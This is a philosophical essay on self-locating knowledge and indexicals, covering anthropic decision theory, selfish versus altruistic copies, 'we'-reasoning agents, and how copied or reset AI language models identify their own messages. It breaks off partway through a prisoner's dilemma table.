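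The problem arises because each parent wants *her own* child to suffer less, although neither is selfish or mistaken about the facts. Two impartial parents would each choose to spare a child 6 hours of pain rather than 4, so they would help each other's children, and both children would suffer less. The same would happen if the parents couldn't tell which child was whose. With credence 1/2 that each child is hers, a parent expects to spare her own child 3 hours by choosing the larger benefit and 2 hours by choosing the smaller. Once the parents find out which child is theirs, each correctly uses that knowledge to help her own child, and both children suffer more.

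Parfit thinks results like this count against common-sense morality, with its special duties to one's own family, because a morality is meant to guide people as a group as well as individually. He argues that it should be revised for such cases so that parents help each other's children. He doesn't think the results refute the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, because that theory is about what is rational for each person individually, and each person has done that.

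A defender of special duties can answer that a parent's duty to her child isn't meant to make children better off overall, so if it fails to do that, that isn't a flaw in the duty. This answer is weaker here than in cases where strangers benefit, because the outcome is worse for the children the duties protect.

A shared goal doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. Two players of Hi-Lo may both choose Low because each expects the other to. But if they agree on High, neither has a reason to back out. By contrast, if the parents agree to help each other's children, each can still do better for her own child by breaking the agreement.

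### What a coupon is worth to an altruist

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* applies these distinctions to Beauty and the coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails, without using her credence about which waking this is. Nick Bostrom's version of the problem shows the role of goals most clearly. In it, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in separate but identical rooms. Each person can buy a coupon. Because the copies are identical, they will all buy or all refuse, so Armstrong calls their decisions *linked*.

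Suppose first that the copies care only about some cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and will spend all their money on it. The cause gains twice on tails, so its average gain from coupons at price x is 1 − 3x/2, the same as from Beauty's plan to buy at every waking, and they should buy at any price up to 2/3. Copies that care about the total welfare of everyone should do the same. (Armstrong adds that such altruists would also care about whoever sold them the coupon, so he has an unconscious machine sell it.)

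Copies that care about average welfare count the gain on tails only once, because each of the two people gains 1 − x and so the average is also 1 − x. The coupon is then worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and they should pay at most 1/2. These are the prices that a thirder and a halfer pay if both follow causal decision theory. Nobody here has used a credence about which copy she is, however, so the difference comes entirely from what the copies care about. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. Someone who thinks that there is a right credence in heads can accept both prices and reply that they answer a different question.

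The average depends on whom it includes. If the copies also care about n other people whom the coupon doesn't affect, the gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) and the loss on heads is x/(1 + n). The highest price they should pay is

(2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n).

This is 1/2 when there is nobody else, 4/7 with one other person, and close to 2/3 with many. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for halfers. When they count themselves as a random member of a group of observers, their credences depend on the size of the group they choose.

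Armstrong justifies the prices with principles about consistent choice. Beauty on Sunday can commit her later selves to a price, unless they forget the commitment or want something different. In Bostrom's version, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, so Armstrong adds a principle that the origin of a problem shouldn't affect the decision. The copies should therefore choose as if they came from one earlier person. He also considers a Beauty who has forgotten her life before the experiment. It seems that she shouldn't pay to get those memories back just to decide about the coupon.

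The theory also applies to agents that aren't exact copies. Armstrong defines a *self-confirming linking* as a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that would be true if both believed it. For two identical agents, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" isn't, because they would reason from it in the same way and reach the same decision. An agent that follows the theory accepts any self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then chooses the best action given the linking and the ordinary odds of the coin.

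For example, suppose two agents serve the same cause, and each has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 0.05 more because it likes the colour. They can still count on deciding alike at any price below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05. An agent that follows causal decision theory wouldn't take part in such an arrangement, since its choice doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong also says that his theory is incomplete for agents that differ, because they need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating.

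### Two ways of being selfish

Selfish copies are harder to advise, and Armstrong thinks selfishness is harder to define than altruism. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it could be either. Under what Armstrong calls *physical* selfishness, Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world with Snow White alone is worth nothing to her. Under *psychological* selfishness, she cares about whoever exists on heads, since that person is psychologically just like her, but only about herself on tails. In the table, each coupon costs x, and the values are Beauty's.

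| What happens | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The psychologically selfish agent's column is the same as that of the agent who cares about the average. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is 1/2 − 3x/4, exactly half that of the agent who cares about the total, so the highest price each would pay is the same. To get from equal payoffs to equal choices, Armstrong needs the further principle that agents should choose alike if their linked decisions would lead to the same payoffs. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle for bringing in evidential decision theory.

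An earlier version of the theory allowed selfish agents only the price of 1/2. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum post by Beluga, argues for 2/3. Suppose that two rooms each contain a gnome before the coin toss, and that a gnome adopts the goal of any human who appears in its room. On heads a human appears in one of the rooms, and on tails in both. A gnome that sees a human should have credence 2/3 in tails by ordinary conditioning, since it was there all along. It will advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3, and the human has no obvious reason to ignore the advice.

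The gnome seems to give bad advice to altruists. If it cares about the total and expects the other gnome to give the same advice, it compares a loss of x at credence 1/3 with a gain of 2(1 − x) at credence 2/3, and recommends paying up to 4/5. Paying that much loses money on average. A reader's comment on the post traces the mistake to leaving out the gnome in the empty room. An altruist who cares about the total in every world should want that gnome's losses counted too, because on heads that gnome would have preferred that the human next door not buy. With all four combinations of room and coin included, the maximum price returns to 2/3.

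But 4/5 is the right price for someone who cares about the total only in worlds where she herself exists. Her expected gain is

¼(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 5x/4.

Nolan's selfless preferences therefore affect what an altruist should do. Two agents may both want everyone to do well, but if only one of them cares about what happens in worlds where she doesn't exist, they should pay different prices for the same coupon.

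Psychological selfishness also makes an agent inconsistent when she learns where she is. Suppose that on heads the machine puts its one person in the first room. A copy who doesn't know her room plans the most she will pay, if told that she is in the first room, for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. On heads, the person she cares about is certain to be in that room, but on tails she has only an even chance of being there. Planning to buy at price x is therefore worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she should plan to pay up to 2/3. Once she learns that she is in the first room, she cares on tails only about the person there. The ticket is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she will pay only up to 1/2. Her limit falls because what she wants has changed, as it does for the egoist who learns that it is B.

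A physically selfish copy doesn't have this problem. If she is equally likely to be in either room on tails, she assigns probability 1/4 to being in the first room with heads and 1/4 to being there with tails. She will therefore pay up to 1/2 both before and after she learns which room she is in. This consistency is a reason to prefer physical selfishness, and therefore the price of 2/3 for the original coupon. Armstrong doubts that either kind of selfishness is stable, since an agent that could change its own definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

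### Selfish values and the choice of policies

The copies in Armstrong's examples start out with definite goals. Wei Dai asks in *Where do selfish values come from?* how an agent that chooses whole policies could have a selfish goal in the first place. His updateless decision theory gives values only to whole worlds, so "what is best for me" has no meaning in it until something specifies who "me" is. He considers three designs for a selfish agent:

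- The agent values only what it perceives, such as its own reward signal.
- The agent has a fixed goal about the world, with a detailed description of itself built into it from the start.
- The agent has a goal about the world that changes. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Agents of the first and third designs would want to change themselves. Before the coin toss, they would want to be the kind of agent that pays when the predictor asks for $100 after tails, but once the coin has landed tails, they refuse. In a simpler example from the discussion below the post, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could become either copy, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2 units.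 Afterwards, the chooser will take the 1 unit for itself.

The second design is consistent, but humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The design also fails to give copies the kind of selfishness that people have, because a duplicate won't care especially about himself. If the description in Dr Evil's goal fits only the man on the moon, his duplicate will have the same goal and will endure torture for that man's sake. If it fits both of them, each will care about both equally.

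Another participant in the discussion replied that an agent doesn't need a description because it can point to itself. He compared this to a memory address, which picks out different data when copied to another computer. Such a pointer works like "I" and would make each copy care about itself. But two agents with the same program would then have different goals, which a value U(w) can't represent. The policy chooser would need a value for each position and would have to decide whose position to use.

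Wei Dai suggests that a selfish agent could freeze its values once it knows who it is, replacing "me" with a fixed description. It would be consistent from then on, like an agent of the third design that rewrote itself into one of the second. But a human might instead think it was a mistake to let observations change what she cared about, and want to return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone. Wei Dai doesn't say which course is right. In the first example with the two buttons, an egoist that froze its values on learning that it was B would press right and get 4, while one that went back to caring about everyone would press left and get nothing.

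## Whether "we" can replace "I"

An agent may need to know who it is to predict the effects of its actions, even if its goal is impartial. Roelofs (2017), in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, argues that agents with the right connections to each other could do without this knowledge. They would think only about what "we" believe, want and do, and none of them would know which member of the group it was. Roelofs calls such agents *selfless*, meaning that they lack knowledge of themselves as individuals.

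The main example is a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who live about a hundred years from now. They want to be "hyper-married" and to regard their two bodies much as other people regard their limbs. They may remember that they were once separate, but they don't want their reasoning to depend on it.

Roelofs still relies on an indexical, since "we" refers to a group that includes whoever thinks it. This invites the objection that nobody can think "we" without first thinking "I and the others". Roelofs replies that people can use a concept before they can define it. Children say "I" before they can explain it as "the thinker of this thought", and someone could similarly learn "we" by living and acting in a group.

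Philosophers have claimed that rational agents need "I" for four purposes. For each purpose, Roelofs looks for a relation between agents that would let them use "we" instead.

### Knowing what one is doing

According to Elizabeth Anscombe and others, people do something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. If you ask someone why he is standing on your foot and he says he didn't know he was, you stop expecting a reason. A selfless agent like Alfie seems to fail this test, because he never knows that *he* is doing anything.

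Suppose someone asks Alfie why he is digging up the lawn. He might answer that he didn't know whether he or Bettie was digging, but that whichever of them it was, they were doing it to plant potatoes. This gives a reason for the digging, so Roelofs concludes that it is enough to know what "we" are doing. That seems right, as long as the couple know that one of them is digging.

### Turning knowledge into action

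Suppose that Alfie's trousers catch fire and Bettie is the first to conclude that the couple should take them off. Ordinarily she would tell him, but a selfless Bettie can't decide to do that, because she doesn't know that she isn't Alfie. So her decision has to move his hands as directly as a person's decision normally moves their own.

Roelofs calls this relation *motor vulnerability*. Alfie is motor vulnerable to Bettie if she can move his body without first working out how. Experimenters can already make a patient's arm move by stimulating the brain, and some devices let brain activity move an artificial limb. Alfie and Bettie would need implants that detect a state of one brain and trigger a movement through the other. The link could be slow or unreliable, as long as neither of them had to decide to use it. People today might briefly manage something similar, as when one partner frowns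 at a stranger and the other punches him, though the first never thought of frowning as a way to make that happen. They would need words for anything more complicated.

The implants take the place of Alfie's knowledge of who he is, because they must send the command to the body with the burning trousers. Like a person's control of their own fingers, sending the command to the right body requires no belief as long as the connections stay the same.

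The couple's perceptions are harder to share. If Bettie's eyes show a cup on the left, the couple must remember that it is to the left of Bettie's body. Otherwise Alfie's arm will reach to its own left, the same mistake made by the robot that copied another robot's message about the charger. The couple have to know where both bodies are and which way each one faces, even if they think of neither as "mine". Roelofs notes that acting on impersonal knowledge also seems to require "here" and "now", which "we" can't replace.

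### Understanding one's own reasoning

In 2000, Tyler Burge argued that thinkers who reflect on their own reasoning need "I" to mark the beliefs they should revise directly. If you discover that one of your own beliefs is mistaken, you should change it at once. Other people's beliefs are different because those people may have different evidence, so it might not be reasonable for them to accept your verdict, and because you can influence their beliefs only by some means, such as talking.

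Roelofs describes a relation that would remove each difference. Agents have *evidential unity* if each automatically has at least the gist of the other's evidence. Two detectives who keep each other informed don't quite qualify, because they have to decide to share what they know. Two poker players who read faces well but can't hide their own feelings come closer, because each knows the other's hand without the other choosing to reveal it.

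The second relation is *cognitive vulnerability*, which lets Bettie revise Alfie's beliefs as directly as her own. For this to count as persuasion and not manipulation, a change to Alfie's beliefs must last only while Alfie is satisfied with the support for it. The two could still draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but their disagreements would be more like one person's changes of mind.

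Sharing evidence can mislead the couple if they lose track of where it came from. If Bettie hears a noise downstairs and the implants pass this on to Alfie, the couple might count one observation as two and become too confident that there is a burglar. To avoid this, they have to remember which of them heard the noise.

### Knowing which reasons are one's own

If Alfie has more reason to protect himself than to protect Bettie, he needs to know which of them he is. He doesn't need to know this if everyone's reasons are impartial, as utilitarians believe. Roelofs argues that the need can also disappear on other views of morality, because relationships already change what people have reason to do. The closer two people are, the less it matters to each which one benefits.

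Agreements can remove other differences. People are normally permitted to give up their own lives to save several strangers, but not someone else's. If Alfie and Bettie have each permitted the other to sacrifice either of their lives in this way, they need to know only that the person at risk is one of them. Similarly, someone who appoints a negotiator is bound by the negotiator's promises. Roelofs calls the combination of extreme closeness and mutual permission *moral unity*. Humans may be incapable of it, or an ordinary wedding may be enough to create it.

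### What a shared goal supplies

Sharing a goal gives agents much of moral unity but none of the other three relations. If Alfie and Bettie rank all outcomes alike, neither needs to know who benefits from an act. They may still lack each other's permission. For example, both might want as many people as possible to survive, but Alfie could still wrong Bettie by sacrificing her without her consent. (Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will deny this.)

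The two machines at the gate already share a goal, but if neither knows whether it is A or B, the gate opens only a quarter of the time. If an engineer connects them so that each can move both levers, both machines can make the single decision "A up, B down". The gate then opens every time, even though neither knows which machine it is, so team reasoning no longer needs the step "I am A". The connection also solves the XOR game, where the machines have to choose different actions. Both can follow a rule such as "the first in alphabetical order goes up", and they will order the same pair of moves.

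Pooling evidence without sharing control can make coordination worse. In the XOR game, machines that compare random numbers win every time, but only because each knows which number it drew. If pooling left each machine knowing only that one of them drew 7 and the other drew 3, they would have to guess and would win half the time. Sharing control without pooling evidence can also fail, because a machine that sees a jammed lever may send different orders from one that doesn't.

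### One agent or three

Bettie thinks, "We don't need bread." Alfie knows that they do, and her judgement changes at once to "We do need bread." Alfie's body is near the shop, so Bettie concludes that they should use it to fetch some, and his legs carry him to the bread aisle. One could equally say that the couple changed its mind and sent its Alfie part for bread. Roelofs accepts that the couple is an agent, but it is less clear whether Alfie and Bettie are still agents themselves.

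The philosopher Carol Rovane holds that having a single rational point of view makes something a single agent. A rational point of view is a set of beliefs, intentions and other attitudes that the agent is committed to fitting together in pursuit of some project. People in ordinary groups can keep separate points of view for their other projects. But Alfie and Bettie share all their evidence, reasons and available actions, so they seem to have only one point of view between them. If so, they have merged into one agent with two bodies, which means "I" when it says "we".

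Roelofs gives two replies. The first counts agents by counting organisms, so two human beings capable of rational thought are still two agents. The second accepts Rovane's test but allows a point of view to have smaller points of view as parts. Signals probably travel faster within Bettie's brain than through the implants, so her thoughts remain more closely connected to each other than to Alfie's. If Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty, he may jump to a conclusion that she rejects, and they may briefly try to move the same arm in different directions. Their struggle is easier to explain if we treat them as two agents.

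Roelofs argues that a single thought can belong both to Alfie and to the couple. When the couple thinks "we need bread", "we" refers to the thinker itself and so works like "I". When Alfie thinks the same thought, "we" refers to a group of which he is only one member.

Rovane could answer that we need the concept of an agent to pick out those we can talk to and reason with, and that nobody can talk to Alfie without also talking to Bettie. Roelofs replies that we also need the concept to explain behaviour.

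This reply works best when the merger is incomplete, but in that case it can again be useful for Alfie to know who he is. Suppose a glass is falling, and each brain moves its own body faster than the other's. Whoever decides to catch the glass would benefit from knowing which hands will respond first. The couple might avoid this problem by sending the command to both bodies and letting the faster one act. Better implants would remove the problem altogether, but they would also remove much of the evidence that there are two agents. Roelofs concedes that the case for counting the members would then be weaker.

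People whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain may be a real example. Some philosophers think these patients have two minds, each of which thinks only of the whole patient, but others deny that there are two. The two halves usually coordinate through indirect cues, but careful experiments can disrupt this coordination, so that the patient does something without knowing why.

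### Promises between Alphex and Betex

Alfie and Bettie started out as individuals who knew who they were when they made their vows. To show that selfless agents needn't start this way, Roelofs imagines two artificial intelligences, Alphex and Betex, that have never known which of them is which. Alphex wants an assurance that Betex will honour promises that Alphex makes on Betex's behalf. Both know this and want to give the assurance, so each promises the other that if it is Betex, it will honour those promises. Alphex's promise is empty because it isn't Betex, but neither knows whether its own promise is the empty one.

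Roelofs is unsure whether this makes Betex's promise invalid, but thinks the promise keeps some moral force, like a contract signed by a sixteen-year-old or someone slightly drunk. If so, Alphex is a little more entitled to make promises for Betex. The next time they exchange promises, Alphex's is no longer completely empty and undermines Betex's less. Repeating this might eventually produce a fully valid commitment, much as children become responsible adults by making choices they are at first only partly responsible for.

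But steady improvement need not lead to full validity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the validity of Betex's promise in each round might be 1/4 plus half its value in the previous round. The values would then be 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and would never exceed 1/2. If each round instead added 1/4 to three quarters of the previous value, they would approach 1. Roelofs's argument needs a reason to expect the second pattern. Children also learn who they are and what they have agreed to, but Alphex and Betex learn neither of these things by repeating the promises.

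Alphex and Betex could avoid the empty promise if each promised to honour whatever the other promises on its behalf. Moral unity has to be mutual anyway, and neither needs to know its own name to make such a promise. Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, could borrow a coat and promise to return it without knowing his. But Lingens knows that *he* is the one making the promise. If Alphex and Betex know this about themselves, each already has some knowledge of itself as an individual. If they don't, it is hard to see how one could give its word to the other. The argument therefore doesn't show that agents who have never known themselves as individuals could achieve moral unity by promising. It might be easier to build agents with one impartial goal, which would make promises much less necessary.

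### Corporations without "I"

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Acting Without Me* that action can't require first-person states, because corporations act without having any. Unlike several people lifting a table together, a corporation can do something that none of its members wants. Suppose everyone on Apple's board wants the price of the iPhone to rise. Each member thinks the others hate them and will oppose whatever they support, so each votes for a price cut. The vote is unanimous, and Apple cuts the price.

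Cappelen and Dever see no reason to think that Apple has first-person states. It doesn't perceive the world from a particular place or have a body to steer towards things. It could even have a policy of never collecting information about itself and still buy materials at a good price. Their evidence that Apple really acts is that people explain, praise and blame what companies do in the same way as what individuals do. Lars Moen challenges the view that treating groups as agents helps to predict and explain their behaviour. If he is right, this part of Cappelen and Dever's argument is weaker.

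One could object that Apple acts only through people, who do have first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who objects this way concedes that an agent can act without first-person beliefs of its own. They also imagine gnomes inside a person moving the person's fingers, much as employees carry out a company's decisions. If small computers replaced the gnomes, the person could still act. Similarly, a company's members might all be robots or computer programs.

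If companies really act, these replies work against the claim that every agent needs a first-person belief. But the company's members may still need to know their own positions. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Apple has two possible spokespeople, and a machine in a sealed vault tosses a coin each day to determine whose statements count. One announces a price rise and the other a price cut, so what Apple has done depends on a coin nobody has seen. Neither speaker needs to know whose turn it is, but each has to know that they are one of the two and that it is time to speak. Similarly, if a company decides that its manager in Ohio should recall a product, someone has to realise that she is that manager.

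Direct connections can replace some of this knowledge. A gnome with its own line to the brain doesn't need to know which arm it is in. But if the brain sends "left arm up, right arm down" to two identical gnomes, each needs to know which arm it is in, which is the same problem the machines at the gate face. Programs may also need to keep track of time. Cappelen and Dever describe an algorithm that takes over Yahoo for Apple when Yahoo's shares fall below a certain price. It has to respond to the current price, not last week's.

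Companies can also fail to recognise themselves. Suppose a phone company keeps urging the maker of a dangerous battery to recall it, unaware that it bought that manufacturer last year. When its lawyers find the contract, the company stops issuing warnings and recalls the battery. The natural explanation is that the company realised "we make that battery", just as Perry realised that he was the messy shopper. Cappelen and Dever could call this an ordinary discovery that two descriptions fit the same thing. They also accept that companies have first-person states if a first-person state is whatever state produces action, but they think this is trivial. The point doesn't seem trivial here, because the discovery changes how the company should use everything it knows about the manufacturer.

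### Who has to know where the target is

A belief about "us" can also move individuals to act. In *How Do Indexical Beliefs Motivate Group Action?*, Faccio Lima (2025) describes hikers who see a bear coming and climb the nearest tree because they believe it is about to attack "us". The leader at the front may not know where all the others are, or who some of them are. Faccio Lima thinks this is a problem for the view that indexical beliefs motivate action by representing where, when or who something is in relation to the believer. But the leader does need to know that she is in the group the bear is about to attack.

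In another example, from Faccio Lima's *Action-Based Indexicality*, Alex tells the 200 students at her lecture about a review session for all 250 in the class. The belief "we will meet at noon" can get her to leave home at eleven, but Faccio Lima argues that it can't lead her to carry out anyone else's departure. The belief is enough here because everyone has to do the same thing. If one person had to bring the key, each would also need to know whether they were that person.

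In a variation on the story of the forest ranger and the bear, a security guard called Andrew sees on a camera that someone is about to shoot Nora. His colleague Jasmin is near Nora but can't see her, so Andrew phones Jasmin and guides her there in time to save Nora. Faccio Lima says that Andrew and Jasmin, as a group, believe that Nora is in danger, thinking of her as "she". Like the ranger, Andrew only needs to know where Nora is relative to Jasmin, while Jasmin has to know where Nora is relative to herself.

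Faccio Lima concludes that having an indexical belief means knowing how to interact with the object of the belief, rather than knowing where that object is in relation to oneself. Andrew knows how to get the group to Nora, and he does so by guiding Jasmin. A defender of the older view could answer that the group's belief locates Nora relative to the member who will reach her, just as a person locates a cup relative to their hand.

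A group's belief may also depend on what only some of its members see. Deja is leading her biology class through Yellowstone when she sees that a bear is about to attack Susan and says, "She is in danger." It seems right to say that the class believes this, even if a few students are busy tying their shoes. Requiring everyone to see Susan would be too strict, and requiring any fixed number of students to see her would be arbitrary. Faccio Lima proposes that only those who act on the belief, for instance by standing in front of Susan, need to see her. Jasmin's case suggests a looser requirement, since she sets off before she can see Nora. She needs enough information to keep correcting her course, and someone else can supply it.

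The example of Andrew and Jasmin counts against the idea that a group believes something only when all or most of its members do. Andrew thinks of Nora as the woman on his screen, and Jasmin thinks of her as the woman Andrew is leading her to. Neither way of thinking would be enough for the other person's job. They can act on the belief together because Andrew's information reaches Jasmin in a form she can use from where she is.

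## AI agents that are copied, reset and tested

Engineers can run many copies of an AI agent, erase its memory, and simulate it before they let it act. These situations resemble philosophers' thought experiments about Dr Evil's duplicate, Beauty's drug and Newcomb's predictor. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that the details of the AI cases are clear, whereas nobody has explained how Newcomb's predictor is supposed to work.

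They also contrast AI agents with people. If people learned that they were living in a simulation, their whole picture of the world would change, and they would want to know who was running it. An AI agent may already know that its developers simulate it, and how and why. It can still wonder whether it is one of the simulated agents, much as each of Lewis's gods can wonder which god he is.

Copying an AI agent raises the same problem as the ring of identical processors. Suppose a program starts two instances of one language model and gives both the same instruction to check two files, one each. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of one). If the model always picks the most likely token, both instances take the same file. Language models commonly draw each token at random according to their predictions, which turns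 the task into the XOR game. The instances then succeed at most half the time, unless someone tells one "you are worker 1" and the other "you are worker 2".

Resetting an agent can put it in the absent-minded driver's position. An instance restored to an earlier state can't tell without outside information whether it has already faced its current decision.

### What "I" refers to for a language model

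*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things that a language model's "I" might refer to. One is the underlying model, which consists of the network's design and its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts). Another is the running process that produced the word. One process can serve many users at once, so "I" might refer to all the instances it is running or only to the one serving the current user. It might also refer to the model together with the stored state of a single conversation.

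An agent that acts within conversations needs to distinguish positions at least as finely as conversations, whatever it says about its nature when asked. Suppose one model is talking to Anne and Bob at the same time in separate conversations, and has to decide in each whose calendar to open. "I am talking to Anne" should be true in the first conversation and false in the second. If "I" referred to the weights in both, and the weights counted as talking to everyone, the sentence would be true in both and wouldn't help the model choose a calendar.

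Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads", rather than to abstract models or particular pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main reasons for this view. The abstract model never changes during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server may process many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move from New York to Texas to California.

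A *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware, avoids these problems. But a company may also switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore identifies the individual with a *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind, because a model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is small compared with the leading models, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions).

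These links can carry something like a plan. Researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was already active before it wrote the first word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it couldn't use Claude's stored results. It would have to compute its own from the transcript, and might end the line with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to a new server, it recomputes nearly the same results, so Beckmann and Butlin don't think the move necessarily introduces a new mind.

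Jonathan Birch has argued that the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion, because only a text record connects one step to the next. The stored results count against that premise. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply instead that Birch looks for the character's mind inside the models, when it arises in the exchange between the models and the user. On their view, the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them is needed to predict the conversation efficiently and accurately, so it can survive a change of model.

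Keeling and Street test this standard on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps predict the game, but the players' minds explain it more simply, so the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street deny that a conversation with a language model has a simpler explanation of this kind. Someone who thinks the model itself has beliefs and desires can reject this claim by treating the model as a player like Callum.

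Beckmann and Butlin think characters may also matter because a cleverly written prompt can make a model abandon its usual behaviour, so even a single conversation may not have one coherent set of goals. They therefore take seriously two further candidates, which combine a *persona*, a stable and recognisable set of dispositions, with either a virtual instance or a model. Both candidates require personas to be more than passing performances. In one experiment they cite, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In one of the models, four directions in its internal activity accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, which suggests that a fairly simple structure underlies them.

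An agent's answer to "Will I still exist tomorrow?" would depend on which of these candidates it adopts. The choice matters less for "Which file is mine?", since the agent has to answer that question within its current conversation.

### Knowing which messages are one's own

The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 was an early attempt to test what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more narrowly whether a model can tell its own messages from other people's, which matters whenever several parties write in the same conversation.

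Chat software labels each message with a role: "Assistant" for the model, "User" for the person, and "System" for background instructions. Li and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the label. They use *self-index* to mean an internal difference that sets the model's own messages apart, and *self-reference* to mean the ability to recognise those messages.

The study covered 25 models with published weights, from 14 developers. Thirteen had a self-index and seven recognised their own messages, some only after reasoning about the question. All seven had a self-index, which would happen by chance with probability 0.004 if the two abilities were unrelated. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 if the message was its own, and never more than 0.07 if it wasn't. Recognition had little to do with general ability, since models with higher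 scores on a test of graduate-level science were no more likely to recognise their own messages.

To test whether the self-index causes recognition, Li and colleagues edited the internal activity of six models, one of them in two modes. Replacing the part that marked a message as the model's own with the values for a User message lowered the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in every case. The reverse edit made every model more likely to claim a user's message, though in one case it closed only 9% of the usual gap. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about arithmetic and the message's content, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

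Li and colleagues also tested whether models use this knowledge when they aren't asked about it. In a number-guessing game, a message says that its writer sets the number. If the model wrote the message, it should reply "Go ahead", but if the user wrote it, the model should start guessing. Two of the edited models, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, could identify who wrote a message but didn't adjust their role in the game to match. In the five model-and-mode combinations that took the right role and passed a control question, at least one of the edits made the model more likely to take the wrong role.

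An agent might mistake another's task for its own. Suppose the two instances that have to check files share a log containing the line "I'll check the first file". An instance that can't tell whether it wrote this line doesn't know which file it should check. Twelve of the 25 models had neither a self-index nor self-reference, although such a model could still use names written in the log.

Even the models that succeeded were responding to the label "Assistant". If the software placed another instance's message under that label, a model would probably treat the message as its own. "Assistant" works rather like "I" because it marks each instance's own messages in that instance's conversation, whereas "worker 1" names the same instance in every conversation.

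### Messages about their sender

Agents can also learn to pick out their own messages without labels. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small neural networks that began without a language. Each agent had a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it saw only at the first of ten steps. At every step it had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. It could also send one of six tokens or stay silent. The reward did not fix what any token should mean.

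Wu and Xiao call a token indexical if it meets three conditions: it carries far more information about its sender's state than about any other agent's, the sender uses it in the same way whatever the context, and the agents do worse without messages. They measure information by *mutual information*, which for a message M and a state S is

I(M; S) = Σ P(m, s) log₂ [P(m, s) / (P(m) P(s))],

summed over all possible messages m and states s. If an agent uses a different token for each of three equally likely states, its message carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, about its own state. It carries 0 bits about its partner's state if the two states are independent and the message depends only on the sender's.

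In all ten training runs, the messages mainly carried information about the sender. Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages. Without them, the rate was 33%, no better than guessing. Each pair developed its own code, and on average a token from an agent trained in another run did not help.

This measure captures less than Perry meant by an essential indexical. "A is in state 2" gives the receiver as much information about A's state as "I am in state 2" does when A sends it, and a thermometer's reading also carries information about the thermometer's own temperature. The agents also did not need to indicate who was speaking, because the receiver always knew which agent had sent a message.

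Another experiment by Wu and Xiao comes closer to self-location. They gave each agent a copy of the message it had just sent, but replaced the copy with a random token a quarter of the time. The agents learned to speak again when the copy didn't match what they had meant to send. Forcing a mismatch raised the probability that an agent would speak at the next step by 23 percentage points. A mismatch made almost no difference to agents trained with a copy of their own message from a different episode, so the response depended on the copy being of the current message.

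In another version, each agent received both its own message and its partner's, unlabeled and in random order. Changing the copy of its own message raised the probability that it would speak by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 for the copy of its partner's. The agents had therefore learned, at least in part, to tell which message was theirs. They could compare both messages with their record of what they had meant to send. The robot Robbie could similarly find itself on a map by moving its arm and checking which robot on the map had moved.

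Despite their title, Wu and Xiao don't claim that the agents are conscious. They study self-reference because several theories hold that a conscious system represents some of its states as its own. They say that, as far as they know, their agents don't meet all the requirements of any such theory. They measure what a message reveals about its sender and how the sender reacts to errors, and an agent could do well on both measures without having any experiences.

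### Simulations within simulations

An agent that knows which messages it wrote may still not know whether the conversation is real. Kovarik and colleagues show how two agents could use this kind of uncertainty to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
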